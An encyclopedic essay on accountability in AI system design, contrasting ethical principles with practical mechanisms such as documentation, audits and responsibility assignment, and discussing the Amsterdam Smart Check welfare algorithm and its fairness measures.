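# Accountability mechanisms in AI system design and the limits of ethical principles

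## What accountability means and what AI ethics principles say

In the study of government, accountability is a relation between someone who has acted and someone entitled to ask about it. A minister answers to parliament, a doctor to a medical tribunal, and a company to a court. The makers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) now face similar demands to answer for what they do, because banks, employers and courts use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. Since about 2016, the most common response has been to state ethical principles, usually as a short list of values such as fairness and transparency that developers should honour. Accountability mechanisms are a more practical response, and include records of how developers built a system, audits of what it does, and rules on who answers for it.

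### Accountability as a relation

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces the word back to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they owned, which royal agents entered in the Domesday Books. Now citizens call the authorities to account, and "accountable" can be general praise for almost any well-run organisation. Bovens wanted a definition that observers could check conduct against, so he used a narrow one: accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

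Scholars dispute the last element. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens argues that without the possibility of a sanction, the actor is only handing over information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can win redress for people without any formal power to punish. A consequence can be a fine, a criminal penalty or just the discomfort of explaining oneself on television, and it need not come from the forum. For example, an audit office that exposes waste usually cannot order anyone to stop, but parliament can do so by putting pressure on the minister. Accountability happens after the fact, but actors who expect hard questions often adjust their conduct beforehand, so it could affect how a system is designed as well as what happens after it fails.

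Bovens classifies accountability by asking to whom an actor owes an account, who owes it, about what, and why the actor feels bound to give it. For AI systems a slightly different list is more useful: who answers, to whom, for what, by what standard, and with what consequence? The list includes a standard because a forum cannot judge conduct without one. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counts formulating and applying such standards as part of accountability. The question of who answers also covers Bovens's question about why the actor feels bound, since an actor that answers only when it likes does not answer in his sense.

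A medical error illustrates these questions. The physician answers to a disciplinary tribunal for their own performance, is judged by the profession's standards, and may lose their licence. Most organisations answer to several forums at once. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, and lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, each with its own criteria. He is unsure about social forums, because interest groups and the general public often lack any power to judge or sanction. An actor that says it answers "to the public" may therefore answer to nobody in particular.

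### Transparency, responsibility and liability

Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability, though people often use the two words as synonyms. If a developer publishes its source code and test results, but nobody has the job of reading them and the developer owes nobody a reply, there is disclosure but no forum.

Responsibility is a broader idea than accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), a person is morally responsible when their voluntary actions have outcomes that make praise or blame appropriate. Most accounts set three conditions: the person helped cause the outcome, could have foreseen it, and acted freely. Responsibility can also look forward, as with an engineer's duty to take care. Someone may be responsible for a harm and never have to answer for it, because nobody asks. Cooper, Laufer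 and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, point out that a party may also have to answer for a harm it had no direct part in, because it has the money to pay, the knowledge to explain, or the senior position. Several languages, including French, German and Japanese, do not have separate words for the two ideas, which makes them harder to distinguish.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for or otherwise make good a harm. It is one kind of consequence, but it can involve very little explanation, as when a company settles a claim. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warned that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that fixating on who must pay hides much of what is useful in the idea of responsibility.

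Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an organisation or official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. The distinction matters for reading ethical guidelines because a company can sincerely claim the virtue even when no such arrangement exists.

### Records, audits and assigned responsibility

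Documentation means structured records of a system's data, design, tests, intended use and limits. It mostly answers the question of what someone is accountable for. A forum can use the records to see which choices the developers made, instead of depending on their memory and goodwill. A record that states the intended use and the expected error rate also sets part of the standard, since anyone can compare the system's later behaviour with it. Cooper and colleagues place such practices among standards of care, meaning what a profession expects of sound work, but add that these standards do not guarantee accountability on their own. A rule or contract must also assign someone to read the records, and somebody must have the power to act on any problems they reveal.

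An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against a stated standard, with reported findings. It answers "by what standard?" and adds evidence on "for what?". It may also answer "to whom?", depending on who conducts it. In an internal audit, the developer's own staff examine the system and usually report to its management. In an external audit, outsiders test the system without the developer's cooperation. In a third-party audit, the developer gives independent auditors access. Bovens counts auditors among his administrative forums, alongside inspectors and ombudsmen, but someone else normally has to impose any consequences.

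Responsibility assignment means deciding, preferably in advance, which party answers for which part of a system. For AI, the usual division is between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Assignment establishes who is responsible and, where the law attaches liability, what consequences they face. It can still leave the standard undefined, as when a contract makes the vendor answerable for errors without stating how many are too many.

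### The problem of many hands

For computer systems, "who?" is often the hardest of the five questions. When many people contribute to an outcome, outsiders struggle to establish who did what. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes government policies that pass through so many offices, over so many years, that the people who shaped them have left before the faults appear. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum analyzed the problem in computing in a 1996 paper, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate and update her analysis.

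Nissenbaum starts from the idea that people are blameworthy when they cause harm through faulty action, and accountable when they step forward to answer for it. She feared that in a computerised society nobody would step forward, some because they were honestly puzzled and others because they were evading blame. The first of the four barriers to accountability she identified is the problem of "many hands", which arises at four levels. Companies make software, and no single person in a company makes all the decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, often on top of code from elsewhere. The finished program then interacts with other programs, which may be unreliable themselves. Hardware also contributes, so a fault may lie in the code, the machine or the connection between them. The other three barriers are the habit of treating "bugs" as a fact of nature, the temptation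 to blame the computer, and software companies' practice of keeping ownership of a product while disclaiming liability for it in the licence terms.

The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Over two years in the 1980s it massively overdosed six patients, contributing to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the causes as software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and tended to ignore them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. Several people could have acted differently, and perhaps no single failing would have killed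 anyone on its own.

Machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data, increases the number of people involved. One group defines the task and picks the data, another chooses and trains the model, and another monitors it in use. Many teams start with a general-purpose model trained by a large company, and that model is also the work of many people. Machine learning also makes errors easier to excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers could describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%, even if negligence caused it.

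Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account. Courts often do this, and it spares them the search for individuals. It can hold the person at the top to account. It can pick any member and hold them answerable for everything, which Bovens thinks suits only small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. The last is the fairest, but it requires tracing who did what, which is difficult when many people are involved. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms through borrowed components as a technical problem that people can work on, not a limit on what anyone can know. If they are right, good records can both inform a forum and let it single out individuals without guessing.

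### What the guidelines contain

The principles-based approach starts with values and addresses accountability relationships later. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them dating from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18, while universities, professional associations, charities and international bodies had issued most of the rest. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. Jobin and colleagues grouped the contents under eleven values, none of which appeared in every document.

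| Value | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, inclusion, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, common good |
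| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

The row for responsibility combines accountability and liability with personal integrity, so we can't tell how many of the 60 documents refer to a forum or a consequence. Probably few do. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines rarely define responsibility or accountability, and that they name very different parties as accountable, including developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry". The guidelines also disagree on whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

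Other surveys chose their documents differently but found much the same themes. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 prominent guidelines, ranging from a 75-word list by Microsoft to a volume of more than 108,000 words by the engineers' association IEEE. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of them. Hagendorff argues that guidelines favour values for which engineers can build technical fixes, and he mentions research on explainable AI as the fix for accountability. Explaining a model's output may well help a forum that holds people to account, but it does not create such a forum. Cooper and colleagues similarly object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it shifts the duty from people to software.

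*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), the largest of these surveys, covers 200 documents from 37 countries and identifies 17 recurring principles. It also repeats a contrast, from an earlier study by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, between two documents that both count as addressing privacy. A 2018 Chinese white paper accepted that AI might gather more information from people than they had consented to give, while an Indian discussion paper called for the population to become aware enough to consent effectively. The surveys measure real agreement on headings such as privacy, but that agreement gives a developer in either country little guidance on what to do.

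Many governments have endorsed such lists. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, and 193 countries signed UNESCO's in 2021. Neither text is legally binding and both mainly address governments, so a company that ignores them faces no penalty under them. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 texts that international bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. It found that accountability was less prominent in the European Union's later documents than in its early ethics guidelines, and that regulatory enforcement and compliance had taken its place. This need not be a loss under Bovens's definition, since a regulator is a forum and a fine is a consequence. However, Golpayegani and colleagues still see gaps in holding data suppliers and model developers to account.

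### The model from medicine

Lists of AI ethics principles resemble the four principles long used in medical ethics: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) cites a comparison by Luciano Floridi and colleagues in which all four reappear, reinterpreted, in AI ethics. In 2019, the European Union's expert group proposed a similar list: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly takes the place of beneficence.

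The medical approach is called principlism. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, describes how it grew out of dissatisfaction with the Hippocratic tradition, after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study had shown the need for explicit principles. The four principles do not settle cases by themselves. Practitioners first have to specify them as definite requirements, such as turning respect for autonomy into a rule that a surgeon obtains informed consent before operating. They also have to balance them, as when an unconscious patient needs surgery at once and cannot consent. In daily practice, clinicians seldom argue from the principles directly. They follow hospital policies and precedents in which others have already done much of the specifying and balancing, and ethics committees, licensing schemes and professional boards assess difficult cases and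 punish misconduct. AI ethics has adopted the principles without these institutions, which is one reason Mittelstadt doubts that they will work as well there.

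## The argument that principles do not tell developers what to do

Mittelstadt argues that AI development lacks four things that medicine has: common aims backed by duties to the patient, a professional history with established norms, proven methods for translating principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. He adds that agreeing on a principle does not mean agreeing on any of the requirements people might derive from it. If he is right, the overlap between dozens of published guidelines is poor evidence of how developers will build systems.

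### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Doctors disagree about what health is, but they share the aim of promoting their patients' health. Professional codes and regulations also impose fiduciary duties on them, which require them to act in the patient's best interests. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. An insurer may buy a system and use it on policyholders, and the developer, the insurer and the policyholders can all want different things from it. The developer's own fiduciary duties are mainly to its shareholders. Mittelstadt concludes that balancing principles can be a cooperative task in medicine but becomes a competitive one in AI, and that employees who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences.

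Medicine has also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and it has revised its standards after failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, covered only professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of the duty to do good. Nazi experiments on people led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee study helped bring about the Belmont Report of 1978. Over time, medicine gave more weight to respecting patients' autonomy. Software engineers have no such record to draw on. The codes of their two largest associations, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, are short and theoretical. AI developers come from many disciplines with different habits, and a team may never learn how its choices affected people.

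Medicine has committees and precedents to help translate principles into practice. The closest equivalent in computing is a set of design methods, such as value-sensitive design, that bring values and affected people into a project. Mittelstadt objects that researchers have tried these methods mainly in universities, where people are more receptive to ethical concerns than in companies, and that consulting the people affected or placing an ethicist in the team costs money. He also objects that the methods are procedural. A team can use them to raise a value during development, but they give little help in measuring how far the finished system reflects that value.

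A patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can end that doctor's career. The ACM and the IEEE can at most expel a member, and since most countries do not require software engineers to hold a licence, an expelled member can keep working. Data protection law gives people some redress over privacy, but in 2019 Mittelstadt found little else comparable.

He argues that shared principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. His proposed additions include documentation of models and datasets, independent audits, and licences for people who develop high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police. He also wants AI ethics to cover the conduct of organisations as well as individual professionals, since a developer can only do what an employer allows.

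### From a principle to a requirement

Mittelstadt's point about requirements would hold even if AI developers had all of medicine's institutions. He describes translation as moving from high-level principles, through mid-level norms, to low-level requirements. Suppose a hospital and a software company agree that a system for detecting kidney injury must respect patients' privacy. They still need a norm, which could be to ask every patient for consent or to use all the records after removing the names. If they remove the names, the engineers need requirements, such as which other details to delete and how long to keep the rest. Someone could accept the principle but reject the norm, or accept the norm but think the requirements too lax. Each step needs its own justification because it involves a new value judgement that depends on the technology, the setting and local rules.

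The 47 guidelines that endorse privacy in Jobin and colleagues' survey therefore do not favor either plan. They share the principle that developers should respect privacy in some sense of the word, but their interpretations of it could still conflict.

Mittelstadt argues that "fairness" and "dignity" are *essentially contested concepts*, a term he takes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. Such a concept has several conflicting meanings, and the one a person adopts depends on their wider political and philosophical beliefs. People can sincerely and rationally hold any of these meanings, so a definition takes a side in the dispute without resolving it. Someone who thinks fairness means treating all applicants identically will want different hiring software from someone who thinks it means correcting for past disadvantage, yet both can sign the same guideline. Statistical measures of fairness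 also conflict, so a developer often cannot satisfy all of them at once.

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) gives another example, the Montreal principle that AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. Information technology helps many people prosper, but it also adds to carbon emissions that harm other creatures, and the principle does not specify how to weigh the benefit against the harm. "Sustainability" is no easier to apply, since the oil and gas industry also promotes its use of AI under that heading. Munn points out that a company can define such terms to fit the product it has already decided to build.

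Principles may have to be broad to win wide agreement. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) observes that almost everyone can support AI for "the benefit of humanity" because the phrase commits them to so little. A pledge not to develop technology for autonomous weapons is specific enough to hold a company to, but it applies to one sector and many people reject it.

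Defenders of guidelines accept that a bare list of values gives too little guidance, but argue that guidelines can be more detailed. One set lists more than 70 requirements under its seven principles. For example, it requires developers to balance accuracy and explainability in a way that suits the setting, and suggests that explanations matter more in policing and accuracy more in healthcare. Defenders consider a requirement definite enough if a person without training in ethics can tell whether a developer has met it, even if it does not prescribe a technical solution. They also argue that people who disagree about what privacy is can still agree on many cases, or adopt an existing legal definition.

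Requiring developers to make a choice and explain it is a good answer to the complaint that guidelines are empty, because it gives outsiders something to examine. It answers Mittelstadt less well, since the developer still makes the choice and someone has to judge whether the explanation is good enough. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether a company has described a system's limits clearly enough for users to have realistic expectations.

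Whittlestone and colleagues would rather work on the conflicts directly. They use "tension" for any conflict between values or goals in which pursuing one seems to require giving up the other, and they pick out four as central:

- using data to improve services, against privacy and individual autonomy;
- making more accurate decisions and predictions, against fair and equal treatment;
- personalising what people see online, against solidarity and citizenship;
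- automating tasks for convenience, against self-actualisation and dignity.

A UK House of Lords committee ignored such conflicts when it said it was unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. Read literally, that would rule out a program that diagnoses a disease better than doctors but cannot fully explain how, even if every patient wanted it. Some of these tensions are strict trade-offs, and someone has to choose. Others exist only because current technology is limited, so research may ease them, but people then have to wait for the benefits.

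Google DeepMind and the Royal Free Hospital faced a real version of the kidney example above when they had to weigh the privacy of patient data against earlier diagnosis of acute kidney injury. Other hospitals will face the same conflict, so a well-argued decision in one place can inform a standard for the rest. Whittlestone and colleagues describe resolving such trade-offs as a complex political process that needs extensive public engagement, but they do not say who has the authority to decide.

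*From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes a method, designed for defence, in which an independent ethics board interprets the official principles. The board, whose members come from several interested groups, first chooses how abstractly to model the system's life cycle, then uses the principles to arrive at ethical criteria for developing and using the system. Mittelstadt complained that AI had no proven methods for turning principles into practice. This method is at least a candidate, though a board with independent members may be harder to set up in a company hurrying to release a product.

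### An experiment with a code of ethics

Critics of principles often cite *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), an experiment that gave eleven short scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers based seven scenarios on posts from an online forum for programmers and adapted four from an earlier study of business students. Two resembled well-known scandals, one in which an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo had taken code home, and "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The researchers favoured scenarios that had divided people in a pilot, because an obvious choice does not require a code of ethics.

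Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code of ethics. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The rest read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any scenario, among either students or professionals. The result did not change when they dropped the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the company description.

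How much this shows depends partly on what the experiment compared. Both groups had read that their employer took ethics seriously, so it tested a specific code against a general reminder. The code also had little room to help in some scenarios. In the Waymo case, 32 of the 34 students without the code chose to stay late at work instead of copying data to a personal drive, as did 27 of the 29 with it. The code had more room to help in others, such as the Dieselgate scenario, where professionals split 21 to 27 with the code and 21 to 32 without it.

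The groups were also small. Where opinion is evenly divided, a gap would be significant on a standard test only if it reached almost 20 percentage points between the two groups of professionals, or about 25 between the two groups of students. McNamara and colleagues needed an even stricter threshold because they tested each scenario separately. On a scenario about collecting user data, 52% of students with the code chose one of the two options, compared with 35% of those without it. Professionals leaned the same way, by 59% to 46%. With eleven scenarios, a gap like that can easily arise by chance, but a modest real effect could also produce it.

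Finally, participants reported what they would do, and people do not always act as they say they would. The researchers used a questionnaire because people interviewed in a pilot had been uncomfortable discussing their own ethical decisions. The experiment is fair evidence that a brief look at a general code does not greatly change developers' stated choices when they already believe that their employer values ethics. It cannot show the effect of training staff in a code for years or disciplining those who break it, and the code was not specific to AI.

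Critics have reported the result more strongly than this. Hagendorff writes that the effectiveness of ethical codes is "almost zero" and that they do not change the behaviour of tech professionals. Munn writes that developers did not alter their established ways of working. But the researchers did not observe anyone at work. In their university's announcement (NC State, 2018), Emerson Murphy-Hill said more carefully that they "were unable to find any effect".

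Research outside computing is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) on unethical conduct at work. It found that merely having a code made no discernible difference, and that codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. The meta-analysis is probably better evidence on codes than the ACM experiment.

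Nineteen students in the ACM experiment mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing. The experiment did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may be more careful in general. Still, the result fits Mittelstadt's view that professions learn their norms from particular failures.

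### Weak enforcement and ethics washing

Hagendorff's main complaint is that even a definite requirement achieves little if nobody enforces it. A company that breaks its own guidelines may damage its reputation, and a professional may lose membership of an association, but neither threat is serious. He quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who said that ethics "plays the role of a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". Hagendorff does record exceptions, such as Google's withdrawal from a military project called Maven after its employees protested, although he suspects that fear for its reputation contributed to the decision.

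Hagendorff also thinks guidelines can do harm, because companies that write their own rules encourage legislators to believe that no law is necessary. Critics call it *ethics washing*, by analogy with greenwashing, when a company publishes ethical commitments to look responsible and put off binding rules but changes little about its products. Munn's example is an external council that Google announced in 2019 to review its projects against its AI principles. The council would have had no power to stop a project. In Bovens's terms, it could have questioned and judged the company, but the company would have faced no consequences.

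Another case is the guidelines that the European Union's expert group on AI published in 2019. *No red lines* (Klöver and Fanta) reported that industry representatives among the 52 experts had succeeded in deleting unalterable principles from the text. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, publicly accused industry of cultivating ethical debates "to buy time". Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on draft passages that the group did not adopt, agreed with him. Both men had lost an argument about the text, so their account calls for some caution, but their description of the final version matches the one in the press.

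It is harder to show that such guidelines hold back legislation. The European Union went on to pass a binding AI law, and nobody knows whether it would have passed a stricter one, or passed it sooner, without the guidelines. Even after that law passed, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of the AI company OpenAI, repeated the warning that companies can offer vague signals, such as an ethics statement, in place of substantive accountability.

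Munn goes furthest, calling AI principles meaningless because people dispute their terms, isolated because both the industry and the degree courses that train its workers neglect ethics, and toothless because breaching them has no consequences. He cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where all the participants said that ethics was important but that their development practices took no account of it. He concludes that principles are dangerous as well as useless, because they divert money and expertise from better work.

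Munn gives no figures for this diversion, and some of the work he prefers depends on principles. He recommends standard documents for datasets and models, along with audits and legal penalties. One auditing scheme he describes would let developers check at each stage how well their work matches the organisation's principles, which they could not do if the organisation had none. His argument therefore works better against principles used alone than against principles in general, which brings him closer to Mittelstadt than his title suggests.

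Defenders of guidelines reply that a lack of enforcement is not a fault in the guidelines. They argue that legislators and standards bodies can build on them, and that a company can make itself legally liable by publicly declaring that it follows a particular set. Defenders cite the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that their own products meet European standards on matters such as safety. The mark is a reasonable precedent for self-certification, but a false declaration is only risky if some authority can punish it. Defenders who cite it therefore concede the critics' main point, that someone outside the company must be able to impose consequences.

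Another defence is that principles shape a profession's culture. "Do no harm" contains almost no instructions for a surgeon, yet medical schools repeat it because it affects how doctors see their work. A doctor who has absorbed respect for autonomy will make sure that a patient understands an operation instead of just getting a signature on the consent form. Rules never cover every case, and people follow them more willingly when they believe in their purpose. On this view, principles that make AI developers care about fairness as well as speed and scale would make later regulation more effective.

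The ACM experiment does not count against this defence, since reading a code once does not test its effect on culture. The medical example does not establish the defence either, because patients gained a right to informed consent as well as doctors who believed in it, and it is difficult to say how much of the change came from each. Those who make the cultural argument generally accept that publishing principles is not enough and that AI also needs binding rules.

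### How much the comparison with medicine proves

Mittelstadt treats medicine as a field where principles have worked fairly well, but he grants that they have not been an unqualified success. Long-standing professional codes did not entirely prevent negligence either. Whittlestone and colleagues cite Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, critics of principlism in medicine, who complained in 1990 that principles mask moral disagreements and that the principle of justice leaves people to decide for themselves what is just. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*, a work on assessing health technologies, attributes principlism's popularity to its simplicity but warns that this simplicity risks leaving out important values.

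Critics make nearly the same complaints about AI guidelines. "Justice" is as contested in a hospital as in a software company, yet doctors manage to use the principle. If principles do worse in AI, the explanation must therefore lie in the institutions around them, since contested concepts alone cannot account for the difference.

Mittelstadt compares AI companies mostly with doctors, who deal with patients in person. Drug makers might be a closer match, since they too sell products for profit to people they never meet. He anticipates this objection. He acknowledges that many new therapies come from the private sector, but replies that strict regulation stops medical institutions from sacrificing patients to profit. This is a good reply, but if regulation can make profit-seeking companies protect patients, then developers do not need to share an aim with the people their systems affect. The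 lack of legal accountability then begins to look like the most important of the four differences.

Some of the other differences may exist partly because medicine is older and built up its institutions gradually. The comparison shows that AI development lacked such institutions in 2019, not that it cannot build them. Mittelstadt doubted that it would build them soon, because AI spans many sectors and earlier proposals to license computing professionals had made little progress.

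*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) suggests that a common aim would not be enough to tell developers what to do. It draws on interviews with 14 people involved in AI systems for combating human trafficking, including police officers, developers, researchers and people from civil society. The field broadly shares a commitment to ending exploitation, so commercial motives cannot explain every disagreement within it. An investigator may care most about evidence for a prosecution, while a group that supports survivors may put their safety first. Choices that seem technical also involve ethical ones. A developer might treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but this also determines who comes under suspicion, because the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work.

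Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people often held genuine ethical commitments, but that their institutions and professions affected which concerns they noticed and which ones reached the design. They object to talk of a "gap" between principles and practice because it implies that the principles are already clear and someone has merely failed to apply them. In their view, people work out what a principle requires as they deal with particular data and users. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot show how common this is, but they support Mittelstadt's claim about translation and suggest that he may have expected too much from common aims.

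Evidence from companies is more plentiful. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know this work from the inside but also have a stake in the findings. The review found that practitioners had become more aware of ethical issues, that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, and that companies were adopting more toolkits, guidelines and documentation. These findings are hard to reconcile with Munn's picture of an industry where ethical questions never arise, although they do not show that published principles caused the change.

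Practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools often did not suit their products. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) cites a survey published the same year in which respondents found it particularly hard to turn ethics requirements into design measures. Seven years after Mittelstadt's paper, the methods he found missing are evidently still not in general use.

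Deng and colleagues recommend regulation that companies can implement and that demands substantive accountability over procedural compliance. They also think policymakers can use the prospect of regulation to get companies to prepare for it. Their review is less useful for judging which measures work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so researchers know much more about what practitioners say than about what changes the systems they build.

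## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a program to choose which benefit applications its staff should investigate. That year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents claiming child care benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam's officials hoped to do better by following the usual advice on ethical AI. They chose a model that people could interpret, tested it for bias, and consulted experts and welfare recipients. Amsterdam's staff spent years trying to apply their principles, unlike the organisations that critics of vague principles mostly describe, which adopt principles and change little.

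Much of the public evidence comes from journalists. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked the city for code and documents in January 2023 and was surprised to get them at once. It explained its analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and told the wider story with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust these figures, some of which differed from the city's internal bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the overall results were the same.

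### How Smart Check worked

Ordinarily, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. Payments may arrive late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, find real errors in a higher proportion of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

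The team used an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that staff could see what raised a score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of addresses on file. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity.

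The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, director of a University of Amsterdam AI laboratory that the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such data can pick up the biases of earlier caseworkers. The city also admitted that its label for an application worth investigating was open to interpretation. Over half of the training cases had that label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

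Smart Check only gave advice. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one enforcement officer would check each flag, a second would investigate if necessary, and an official from another department would decide on the application. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, adds that the officers used a checklist meant to stop them from simply trusting the model. On the application form, the city told people about the algorithm and let them refuse it. Nobody did, but people who urgently need money may not feel free to refuse, so this is weak evidence that they approved.

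The city's data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and the city's Personal Data Commission, whose vice-chair is the legal scholar Çapkurt, all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. Council members said that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and the team removed age and reduced the number of variables. The council still advised the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate.

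The Participation Council could only advise, so the city was free to go ahead, and it did. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), the elected city council abolished the Participation Council, citing an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check.

### Four measures of fairness

Everyone involved could agree that the model should not discriminate, but the team still had to decide what to measure. A model can flag an application rightly or wrongly, and it can also pass one rightly or wrongly. From the numbers in these four categories, Lighthouse calculated several measures for each group:

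- The *flag rate* is the proportion of the group that the model flags.
- The *false discovery rate* is the proportion of the group's flags that are wrong.
- The *false positive share* is the proportion of the whole group that the model wrongly flags.
- The *false positive rate* is the proportion wrongly flagged among those in the group whose applications did not need investigating.

The last two are easy to confuse because they count the same people, but they divide by different totals. The first two columns of figures below are Lighthouse's results for the city's first model. The third shows what would happen if the model wrongly flagged fewer non-Dutch applicants, so that their false positive share fell to the Dutch level, but still correctly flagged as many as before.

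| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | 49.1% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 27.9% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 34.0% |

The first model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of the measures and Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate. It flagged about 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore more likely to face a needless investigation, although a flag was more likely to be a mistake when the applicant was Dutch.

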